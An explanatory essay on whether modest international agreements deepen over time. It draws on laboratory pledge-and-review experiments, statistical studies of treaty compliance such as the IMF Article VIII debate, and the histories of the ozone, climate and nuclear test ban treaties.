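*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the Paris Agreement's system of pledges and reviews with 195 students in groups of five. Each player held 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the probability of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. The group therefore did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned most by keeping all their chips.

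Each group first set a target, and its members then announced pledges and made their contributions in two stages. In some groups, the players also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. The largest increase in contributions, 19 per cent, came when players knew they would be graded at the end. The average probability of catastrophe then fell from 84 to 62 per cent, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. In every version, groups pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged.

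The successful groups gave more in the first stage. Members of the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips gave an average of 12.6 chips each in that stage, compared with 5.8 in the 6 groups that contributed 50 or fewer. Only one of the successful groups had a player who gave five chips or fewer at that stage, while the unsuccessful groups had between one and two such players on average. When some players gave little, others cut their own contributions in the second stage, and the grades did little to prevent this.

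Review had a larger effect when players could reject each other's pledges. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021), 310 participants played a two-person game for 20 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed to the common fund returned 0.75 units to each player. In the ordinary version, contributions took effect at once. In the review versions, players announced pledges, saw each other's and then voted on whether to accept them. If either player voted no, there was no deal, and in the simplest review version both kept their 12 units.

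Average contributions were 2.6 in the ordinary game and 5.5 in the simplest review version, even though 30 per cent of its deals collapsed. Contributions fell steeply over the 20 rounds in the ordinary game, but not in the simplest review version. In two further versions, players received either 6 or 18 units if the deal collapsed, depending on chance, and average contributions were only 3.5 and 3.3. Players earned about 10 per cent more in all three review versions than in the ordinary game.

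The vote protects generous players and puts pressure on the others. Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6. If the deal goes ahead, the generous player ends with 13.5 and the other with 19.5. A no vote would leave the generous player 1.5 worse off and the other 7.5 worse off. People who are willing to cooperate if others do can therefore pledge a lot without risk and reject a partner who offers too little. A model by Harstad, which inspired the experiment, predicts that such a vote helps only when players are unsure how much a breakdown would hurt each other. Lippert and Tremewan found that the vote helped even without that uncertainty.

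The two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of players, so the power to reject may not fully explain why their results differ. The comparison still fits the enforcement view, because the vote, unlike the grades, let each player penalize a low pledge. Once the Paris Agreement was in force, no country could cancel the others' pledges by objecting to one of them. A country could withhold or withdraw its own effort, but it would share the damage from the resulting emissions.

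### From students to states

Economists can run the same game in a laboratory with and without a review. Barrett and Dannenberg present this kind of comparison as the purpose of their experiment, and they do not offer the experiment as a forecast of what the Paris Agreement will achieve.

The sums were small. Participants in Beijing earned about $3 on average, and the "high" stake of 14 points was worth roughly five US cents. Kartal and colleagues paid more, about €33 per person. With such small sums, being generous cost participants little. Many of the students who returned trust said they wanted to cooperate, and the best division of stakes in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues depends on there being such people. A government that answers to an industry or an army may be less able to be generous, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what states would do.

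The players also had advantages that governments lack. They knew exactly what every outcome was worth, and in most of the games they could see what others had contributed. Before the Paris conference, countries stated their pledges in terms that were hard to compare, such as total emissions, emissions relative to the size of the economy, or cuts from a projected trend. Barrett and Dannenberg add that the incentive to leave the work to others generally grows with the number of players, and few of these games had more than five players.

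In other respects, governments are better placed. They can talk to each other, while most of these players sat at separate computers and could not. They also deal with the same partners for decades on many subjects, which gives them more ways to respond to a breach.

These experiments are more informative about trust between partners than about the other ways a modest agreement might lead to a deeper one. The economists fixed the payoff for each outcome, so players could learn about each other but could not make cheating less profitable, as cheaper clean energy might. The experiments also did not involve setting up inspectors, training officials or creating domestic groups with a stake in the agreement, so evidence on those effects has to come from actual treaties.

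## What comparisons of many treaties show

Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, estimates that about 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties are in effect, so researchers have plenty to compare. But they can't assign states to treaties at random, and most disagreements about this evidence stem from that limitation.

### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs reports the most direct test of the enforcement view, using figures that he and his colleagues presented at a conference in 1997. They read the texts of fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed:

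- 35 had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration.
- 5 allowed a response such as "appropriate action", which was too vague to classify.
- 10 named a specific sanction, a fine or enforcement under domestic law.

They then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. To estimate depth, they compared how members behaved when the agreement was signed with recent published accounts of its impact. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

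Downs concludes that states usually attach penalties to the deep agreements they make, but this is less certain because he measured depth by what members did, not by what they promised. Suppose two treaties both require a 50 per cent cut in pollution, but only the first has fines. If members obey the first and ignore the second, the first scores as deep and the second as shallow. The correlation could therefore arise because governments want penalties in place before they promise much, because penalties make them keep their promises, or both. Both explanations fit the enforcement school, but they predict different failures for a modest start without penalties. Under the first, governments would refuse to promise more later, while under the second they might promise more and not deliver.

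Using behaviour at signing as the baseline also counts changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the treaty. This error would not create a correlation if it were equally common in all fifty agreements, but it may be more common in the strictly enforced ones, because governments may accept penalties more readily when they already expect to meet the target. Those agreements would then look deeper than they are. The sample also leaves out any strict treaty that attracted too few members to enter into force.

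Downs says the cleanest test would compare deep agreements that differed only in whether they had enforcement. But if the enforcement theory is right, there will be few deep agreements without enforcement to study. He calls his data a small first step and advises readers to be sceptical of them.

### Broad and soft against small and strict

Downs and his colleagues also used the fifty agreements to compare two ways of starting. Fourteen had all the features that the transformational school recommends, including wide membership and soft initial obligations. Seven followed sequential widening and had much stronger enforcement. The remaining 29 fitted neither description.

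The median sequential agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the fourteen transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The sequential agreements increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent, enough to take a group of five founders to about twenty members. This growth counts against the prediction that states will avoid agreements that have penalties or that they did not help design.

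The figures are less precise than they look. With only seven sequential agreements, a single one can dominate the average. If six of them had doubled in size and the seventh had grown from 4 members to 66, the average growth would be almost the same. Fast growth can also leave a small group small, since twenty members may still be far fewer than a broad agreement had on its first day. And if the depth scale does little more than rank agreements, we can tell which of the two medians is higher, but the figure of 53 per cent is not meaningful.

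The founders of the sequential agreements were probably also keener than average. Downs partly addressed this problem. A few Scandinavian states can usually agree on more than all of Europe can, so he controlled for the number of members, and the difference in depth remained. But controlling for size doesn't account for how keen the members were. Keen founders would more readily accept both strict rules and penalties, and they might have cut their pollution without either.

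Supporters of the transformational view could add that Downs looked too early. He notes that many environmental institutions were still relatively young, and the transformational approach is supposed to work slowly. The climate convention, for example, was five years old in 1997. This defence is weaker for older agreements, because the depth score covered all changes since signing. A soft agreement that had deepened over twenty years should therefore have scored well.

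The comparison is reasonable evidence that broad, soft agreements often achieve little in their early years. It is much weaker evidence that adding penalties would have helped them, because the states that chose penalties may already have differed from the rest.

### Do treaties change states or sort them?

Political scientists have debated this problem most thoroughly in the case of Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts the article promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay bills abroad, such as for imports or loan interest. Members may accept it whenever they like but can never withdraw their acceptance. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach.

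Article VIII is therefore a good test of whether a promise without formal penalties changes what governments do. If it does, an early agreement could influence them before anyone has agreed on sanctions. But signing may only show which governments were already willing to comply, in which case it will not change what the others do.

In the data for 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not. But a similar gap can arise simply because countries that already restrict payments less are more likely to sign. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 reformers restrict payments in 10 per cent of years and the other 50 do so in 80 per cent, whether or not they sign. If 40 of the reformers and 10 of the others sign, the signatories will restrict payments in 24 per cent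 of years and the rest in 66 per cent, a gap of 42 percentage points even though the treaty has no effect.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tried to remove such differences by comparing countries in similar economic conditions. Using data on 133 countries, she controlled for trade shocks, growth, reserves, borrowing from the IMF and the time since a country last restricted payments. A country that had not signed had an 87 per cent chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 69 per cent for an otherwise similar signatory. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction. It had almost disappeared by the sixth year, when few countries went back to restrictions, whether or not they had signed.

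Simmons attributes the effect to reputation among investors and traders. Signatories broke the rule more often when their neighbours did, and countries known for the rule of law broke it less often. Countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to impose restrictions, which is hard to explain if the IMF was enforcing the rule through its loans. On Simmons's account, markets penalised countries that broke the promise, so an enforcement theorist could accept the result.

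### The case for sorting

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments had changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70 to 31 per cent. In those last four years, they behaved no differently from countries that had already signed, once she had controlled for economic conditions. Even earlier than that, they restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

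The IMF's practice helps to explain this. Its staff first encouraged governments to remove their restrictions, and usually urged them to accept Article VIII only after they had done so.

Economic controls cannot deal with this if the real cause is something nobody measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore used a selection model, which estimates the influence of hidden traits in three steps:

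1. One equation predicts which countries sign, and two more predict restrictions, separately for signatories and non-signatories.
2. The model checks whether the errors in these predictions are related. If countries that sign unexpectedly also have unexpectedly few restrictions, some hidden trait is probably behind both.
3. With that trait held constant, the model predicts how often an average non-signatory would restrict payments if it had signed and if it had not.

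She found strong evidence that signatories shared an unobserved trait. After she accounted for it, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that.

Von Stein argues that the treaty is still useful because a government has to make difficult reforms before it can join. Investors can trust a signatory because it has made those reforms, even if the promise itself does not constrain it. In the models of starting small, a difficult first step exposes an unreliable partner in the same way.

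### Two replies

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it has more to lose by breaking the rule in a crisis. They also argued that reforms made before signing may be an effect of the treaty, since a government that fears breaking a promise has reason to prepare before making it. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and noted that countries restricted payments less in the year they signed than in later years, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation for keeping the rule.

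Their statistical criticism was more damaging. Von Stein's signing equation included a variable that marked the years after a country had signed. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicts signing perfectly and the equation has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model assuming that hidden traits did not matter, and the estimated effect in the second year after a restriction rose only from about 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, particularly how each accounted for the passage of time.

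Simmons and Hopkins then used a method called matching. For each country that signed, they looked for a similar one that did not, and compared the two over six years. The two countries had restricted payments equally often in the four years before one of them signed. They also looked for signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and by 24.2 points in the year after. The margins of error were wide, and the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43.

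Matching cannot account for a trait that nobody measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Their result is also complicated by the IMF's general expectation that countries would lift their restrictions before signing. In one of their matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed, so part of the fall in restrictions may come from that condition and not from the promise. This might be good news for a government designing an agreement, because it suggests that some states will change their behaviour to be let in, which sequential widening relies on.

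Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to the dispute with a model that, like von Stein's, allows for hidden traits but makes weaker assumptions about how they are distributed. They first tested the competing methods on artificial data with a hidden trait. Matching missed the true effect by at least 41 per cent in every test, while their own method missed it by no more than 7 per cent. These tests were hard for matching because it assumes there are no hidden traits.

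| Study | How it deals with sorting | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of about 27 |
| von Stein | Models hidden traits | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden traits with weaker assumptions | 6 points on average for signatories, lasting at least ten years |

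Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were partly right. Signing did change behaviour, by less than Simmons had estimated but for longer. They also estimate that signing would have reduced restrictions by 10.5 points among the countries that stayed out, nearly twice the effect on those that joined. This fits sorting, since the countries that joined had less to change. However, their estimate of how closely unobserved traits link signing to restrictions is very imprecise, so the gap between the two groups is less certain than the effect on signatories.

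If that gap is real, it partly supports both schools. The transformational school is right that the reluctant states are the ones an agreement could change most. But they are reluctant because they would have to change more, so they will be hard to attract to an agreement that requires real change, and joining one that requires nothing will not change them.

Even when a promise carries no formal penalty, a government's own citizens might also press it to comply. In her later review, Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz, who found that people were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. She warns that survey answers do not translate easily into pressure at elections. She also discusses Xinyuan Dai's theory that international bodies with no power to punish still produce information that voters use against their governments. This requires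 voters to care about the issue and learn something new from the treaty body.

Article VIII is a clear rule that stayed the same throughout, so these studies can show whether signing it changed what governments did. Even with better statistics, they could not show whether signing made governments more willing to accept a stricter rule later. A lasting effect of about 6 points would help an agreement survive, but it is small compared with the changes a deep agreement requires.

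### Does breadth cost depth?

The case for starting with a few states assumes that a large group can agree only on weak rules. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that this follows from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's bargaining model, the trade-off between the number of members and the strength of the rules disappears for a broad class of problems once members can set their policies at different levels.

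The earlier example of five states that each emit 100 units shows why. Three would accept a 40 per cent cut, but the other two would accept only 10 per cent.

| Agreement | Total cut |
|---|---|
| All five make the same 10 per cent cut | 50 |
| The three willing states cut by 40 per cent and the others stay out | 120 |
| All five join, three cutting by 40 per cent and two by 10 per cent | 140 |

The last agreement requires as much of the willing states as the small one does, and it also includes the other two states. It works only if the willing states will accept the larger cut while their competitors do less, and if the rule can be stricter for some states than for others. Governments can set different emission targets for different countries, but it is harder to see how a ban could bind some members only partly.

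In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier explain why uniform agreements tend to be shallow even when a founding state is willing to pay others to join. If every member gets the same terms, the founder has to offer all of them what the most reluctant one demands. In an invented example, four states would join for payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each negotiation costs the founder 5. Uniform terms would cost the founder 40 in payments alone, while four separate deals would cost 36, including negotiations.

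- A single treaty that pays everyone 10 costs 45 (four payments of 10, plus one negotiation).
- Four separate deals cost 36 (payments of 16, plus four negotiations).
- A treaty that pays everyone 3, with a separate deal that gives the last state another 7, costs 29 (payments of 19, plus two negotiations).

The mixed arrangement is cheapest, although the founder would do better to leave out the last state if its membership is worth less than 15. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the obligations common to all members will probably be shallow, and that founders can add depth more cheaply through separate deals with the states that find compliance most costly. They cite the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which combines a multilateral treaty with American security guarantees to particular countries. A shallow treaty can become part of a deeper arrangement in this way without any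 change to its text. The model assumes that the founder has the money and the will to pay for the separate deals.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested which features of a treaty put countries off joining. They treated depth as several separate features, and the results differed between them:

| Feature of the treaty | Effect on participation |
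|---|---|
| Specific obligations | Lower |
| Monitoring and enforcement | No reduction |
| Assistance to members | Substantially higher |
| Procedures for settling disputes | Higher |

The first result supports the transformational school's advice to begin with soft obligations, at least as a way of attracting members, but the second contradicts its advice to avoid penalties. Governments seem to care more about what exactly they are promising than about the consequences of breaking the promise. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a global treaty to get more countries to join.

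The result on enforcement calls for some caution because negotiators may include penalties mainly when they expect governments to accept them, which would hide any deterrent effect. Governments may also join because they doubt that anyone will use the penalties. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* distinguishes depth on paper (what members agree to do) from depth in practice (how they behave). Bernauer and colleagues studied treaty provisions, whereas Downs tried to measure changes in practice. A treaty could therefore have strict provisions and many members, as Bernauer and colleagues find possible, and still count as shallow by Downs's measure.

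The trade-off may also weaken with time. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it exists when a group of states makes its first trade agreement, because the members of a large group want many different things at that stage. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If they are right, a large group's size need not prevent it from deepening a shallow first agreement, which is what supporters of a broad start hope. But groups disappointed by their first agreement may never negotiate another, so comparing first agreements with follow-ups could make deepening look easier than it is.

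## Case histories: ozone, climate and nuclear arms

The histories of the ozone, climate and nuclear arms treaties are better suited than comparisons of many treaties to showing how much a first agreement contributed to what followed. Such comparisons can show whether members behave differently from other states, but they reveal little about how one agreement leads to the next. In all three cases, governments began with a commitment that left most of the problem untouched and later tried to go further.

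### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but governments could not agree on international limits. Each side favoured a rule it already followed at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted all countries to give up the spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity.

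In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments therefore promised only to cooperate on research and share information. Two and a half years later, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which they have tightened many times. HCFCs and HFCs, which appear in the table, are replacements for CFCs. HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs don't damage it but warm the climate.

| Meeting | Main commitments |
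|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Research and exchange of information, with no limits |
| Montreal, 1987 | Industrialised countries freeze five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Industrialised countries end CFCs by 2000, and members set up a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Industrialised countries end CFCs by 1996, and limits on HCFCs begin |
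| Montreal, 2007 | Developing countries end nearly all use of HCFCs by 2030, ten years sooner than planned |
| Kigali, 2016 | Most industrialised countries cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries follow later |

The Vienna Convention probably contributed little to the ozone protocol that followed. UN talks on ozone had started three years before the convention, so much of the negotiating process was already in place. Its signatories did ask for workshops and further talks, which gave them a timetable for a protocol. But two months after they signed, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. That news would have put pressure on governments even without the convention.

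There is a much stronger case that the Montreal Protocol caused the deeper cuts that followed. Its first cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere, but it included several provisions for strengthening them.

One was a regular review, in which members had to reconsider the limits at least every four years using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects and technology. Many of the technology experts worked for companies that used CFCs, so they could tell governments which uses had a workable substitute and how soon factories could switch.

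The protocol also gave members a quick way to act on those reports. If they cannot reach consensus on a faster schedule for a chemical already on the list, a two-thirds majority that meets certain further conditions can adopt it. The decision binds every member after about six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting used both procedures. Its faster schedule for CFCs took effect in March 1991, but its amendment did not take effect until August 1992.

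*A Dynamic Institutional Theory of International Law* (Frischmann 2003) uses the ozone treaties to explain why states create such procedures. Models of repeated games usually assume that the same game recurs, but new science or technology can change what each state gains by cooperating. States know this when they sign, so they set up bodies that can adjust the commitments without renegotiating the whole agreement. The enforcement school's tariff model leaves out such changes because its payoffs are fixed.

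In London, members also promised developing countries $160 million over three years to help them switch, and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both expected to need many more refrigerators, so their growing use of CFCs could have offset much of the cuts by richer countries.

The protocol also required members to stop buying CFCs, and later goods that contained them, from countries outside the treaty. In an invented example, an outsider earns 100 a year by exporting refrigerators, and replacing CFCs would cost it 40 a year. If members make up 20 per cent of its export market, it stays out, because it loses only 20. At 60 per cent it would lose 60, so it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. The drafters seem to have understood this principle. The protocol could not enter into force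 until states responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it, so the trade limits applied to most of the market from the start.

#### Would the cuts have come anyway?

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the first cuts in CFC emissions did not need a treaty. They studied countries' reductions between 1986 and 1989 and found that the pattern fitted a model in which each government acts alone, with richer countries cutting more. The economist Scott Barrett had used a theoretical model in 1994 to reach a related conclusion, that if nobody can enforce a treaty from outside, many countries will join only when it adds little to what they would have done without it.

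An American government analysis from the time estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. Most of the benefits would come from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those estimates, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

However, Murdoch and Sandler's study period ended just as the first limits took effect. Governments were already negotiating in 1986 and signed the protocol in 1987, so some of the early cuts may have been preparation for it. Their finding is also weak evidence about the later phase-out in developing countries, which had less money and less to gain. In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett himself credited the protocol's trade restrictions with getting countries to join and stay.

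Substitutes for CFCs are the other rival explanation. Downs pointed out that American companies had substitutes before they lobbied for a ban, which suggests that the technology came first. But DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had studied substitutes in the 1970s, stopped around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as international talks advanced. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so companies had little reason to develop them unless they expected limits. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, shortly after an international scientific panel found that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The panel was not part of the treaty, so the science behind the London decision came partly from outside it.

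Rich countries would probably have made cuts on the scale of the 1987 protocol within a few years anyway, but the protocol probably brought the worldwide phase-out forward and may have been necessary for it. Of the three histories, ozone provides the strongest support for deepening agreements over time. It provides less support for starting without penalties, because the protocol already had numerical limits and trade restrictions in 1987.

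Enforcement also mattered later. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, other members restricted its CFC exports and tied financial help to progress. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000, after donors paid for the closure. Both schools can cite this episode as evidence, since Russia lacked money and also faced a penalty.

### Climate: from the 1992 convention to Paris

Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of an economy, so limiting it affects far more people than limiting CFCs. In the 1992 climate convention, industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention required its members to review at their first conference whether that aim was adequate. At that conference, held in Berlin in 1995, they decided it was not and agreed to negotiate numerical targets.

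The result was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries promised to cut their average emissions in 2008 to 2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The convention helped to produce this stricter agreement by supplying the review, the annual conference and the emissions inventories from which negotiators worked. The convention also divided countries into two groups, and the Berlin decision exempted developing countries from new commitments. The United States objected to that exemption and never ratified the protocol.

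The agreement then became shallower. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010), a study of the negotiations, attributes the original protocol's flexibility largely to uncertainty about the costs and effects of climate change. It attributes the further loosening after 1997 to self-interest and bargaining power instead. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, and the remaining members had good reason to keep Japan as well. In the talks that followed, countries with large forests won generous credits for the carbon their trees absorb, and Russia's allowance nearly doubled. Members can evidently use procedures for adjusting a treaty to weaken it as well as strengthen it.

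Kyoto also had a penalty, but countries could avoid it. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next commitment period. The penalty could deter only a government that planned to accept a target for that period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Japan and Russia refused new targets. A smaller group, led by the European Union, agreed in 2012 to an amendment requiring an 18 per cent cut for 2013 to 2020, but it entered into force only on the last day of that period.

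In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each country sets for itself every five years. Cooperation became much broader, since China, India and other large developing countries now had pledges of their own. Whether it also became deeper depends on what those countries do.

#### Have pledges risen?

Many countries have deepened their climate pledges, at least on paper. In 2015, the European Union pledged to cut its emissions to 40 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030. It raised this to 55 per cent in 2020, and in 2025 it set a range of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent for 2035. China had previously promised only to slow the growth of its emissions and then let them peak, but in 2025 it pledged to cut them to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035.

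The latest round of pledges has made hardly any difference, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. The report projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. But changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C.

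Governments have made more pledges since, but the outlook is no better. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national climate policies, reviewed the completed round of pledges in *Warming Projections Global Update* (November 2026). It projects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, the same as a year before. Under current policies, it projects 2.7°C, slightly higher than its projections from 2021 to 2024, mostly because of better data. It finds that climate action has stalled for five years, with reversals in some countries, including the United States, Canada and New Zealand, offsetting progress in others.

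Official figures for 2035 look contradictory at first because they use different starting points.

| Report | Cut by 2035 if countries keep their pledges | Cut needed for 1.5°C | Cut needed to stay below 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, October 2026 (from 2025 levels) | 11–15% | 45% | 24% |
| UN Climate Change, October 2026 (from 2019 levels) | 6–9% | 60% | 37% |

The UNEP figures come from the report's official summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints. Its 1.5°C pathway allows temperatures to exceed that limit before returning to it by 2100, because UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid this. The other figures come from a review of 154 national pledges, described in Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The higher end of the 6 to 9 per cent range assumes that countries also meet their conditional targets,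 such as those that depend on receiving aid. A year earlier, the UN had estimated a cut of 10 per cent, but that estimate included the American pledge and guesses for many missing ones, so the fall from 10 per cent does not show that other countries lowered their ambitions.

Pledges are also a poor guide to depth. According to the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and those already on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. The countries on track resemble the invented country in the first section that capped its emissions at 85 when they were already heading for 80. The ratchet effect seen in laboratory experiments may be one reason for these weak targets.

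#### The treaty or cheaper energy?

UN officials credit the Paris Agreement with greatly reducing projected warming. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (December 2026), Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, says that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if countries keep their current pledges. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft declaration for the November 2026 climate conference, makes a similar claim more cautiously, attributing the 4°C figure only to some projections from before the agreement.

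Projected warming can fall for reasons other than a treaty. UNEP's summary notes that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted. Stiell reports that renewables made up more than 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide last year, and that over 90 per cent of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would. A country that saves money by building solar farms would probably build many of them without a treaty.

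Emissions have also grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement. UNEP puts the increase at 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent a year since. Over ten years, the earlier rate would have raised emissions by about 18 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent at the later rate, a difference of roughly 5 billion tonnes a year by 2025. But the slower growth also reflects the pandemic and changes in China's economy, so this difference is not an estimate of the agreement's effect.

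National policies account for some of the change. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies, and that those for electricity found emissions 9 per cent lower, on average, than they would otherwise have been. The treaties deserve credit only for the policies that governments adopted because of them. The clearest example is the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005, before the Paris Agreement, largely to meet its Kyoto target. That market outlived Kyoto. Governments had mixed motives for the early subsidies that helped to bring down the price of solar power, including support for local industry and opposition to nuclear power.

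The latest conference gives little sign that the talks are making reluctant governments more willing. At Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a "pact" that did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for an advocacy network that often speaks for developing countries, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. Governments also failed to agree on guidance for future pledges or on the programme meant to raise ambition before the next round, and postponed both.

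Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries endorsed a goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035, and smaller coalitions are drawing up plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Willing states are moving ahead in groups, as advocates of sequential widening recommend. However, these groups have no penalties and may require little beyond what members already planned.

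The 1992 convention helped bring about Kyoto, but Kyoto did not lead to a deeper successor. Under Paris, more countries make pledges and report on them. By November 2026, 140 had filed their first two-yearly progress reports. This institutional growth may have helped governments adopt policies at home. But falling energy costs explain at least as much of the better outlook, and the most recent pledges have added little to it.

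### Nuclear tests: from a partial to a complete ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

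In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests that they could verify without inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permits them underground. The treaty moved its members' tests underground, which benefited public health, but it did not make them test less. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

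Deepening the limits on nuclear testing took decades. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but they did not ratify the agreement until 1990. In 1996, the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

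The partial test ban contributed somewhat to the complete one. Its preamble committed the three governments to seek an end to all tests, and non-nuclear states held them to it. In 1995, the nuclear powers needed those states' support to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, so they promised to finish a complete test ban by the following year. The preamble's vague promise gained force when non-nuclear states could withhold their support for the extension.

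But the partial ban may also have delayed the complete one. Fear of radioactive fallout had driven public protest against testing, and moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout. With less pressure at home, governments had less reason to accept the drawbacks of stopping.

Monitoring improved mainly through work separate from the treaties. The United States had begun a large programme of seismic research before the partial ban, to tell earthquakes from explosions. From 1976, an international group of scientists in Geneva designed and tested a shared network of seismic stations, which became the basis for the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty. This shows that governments can develop ways to verify a ban long before they agree to it.

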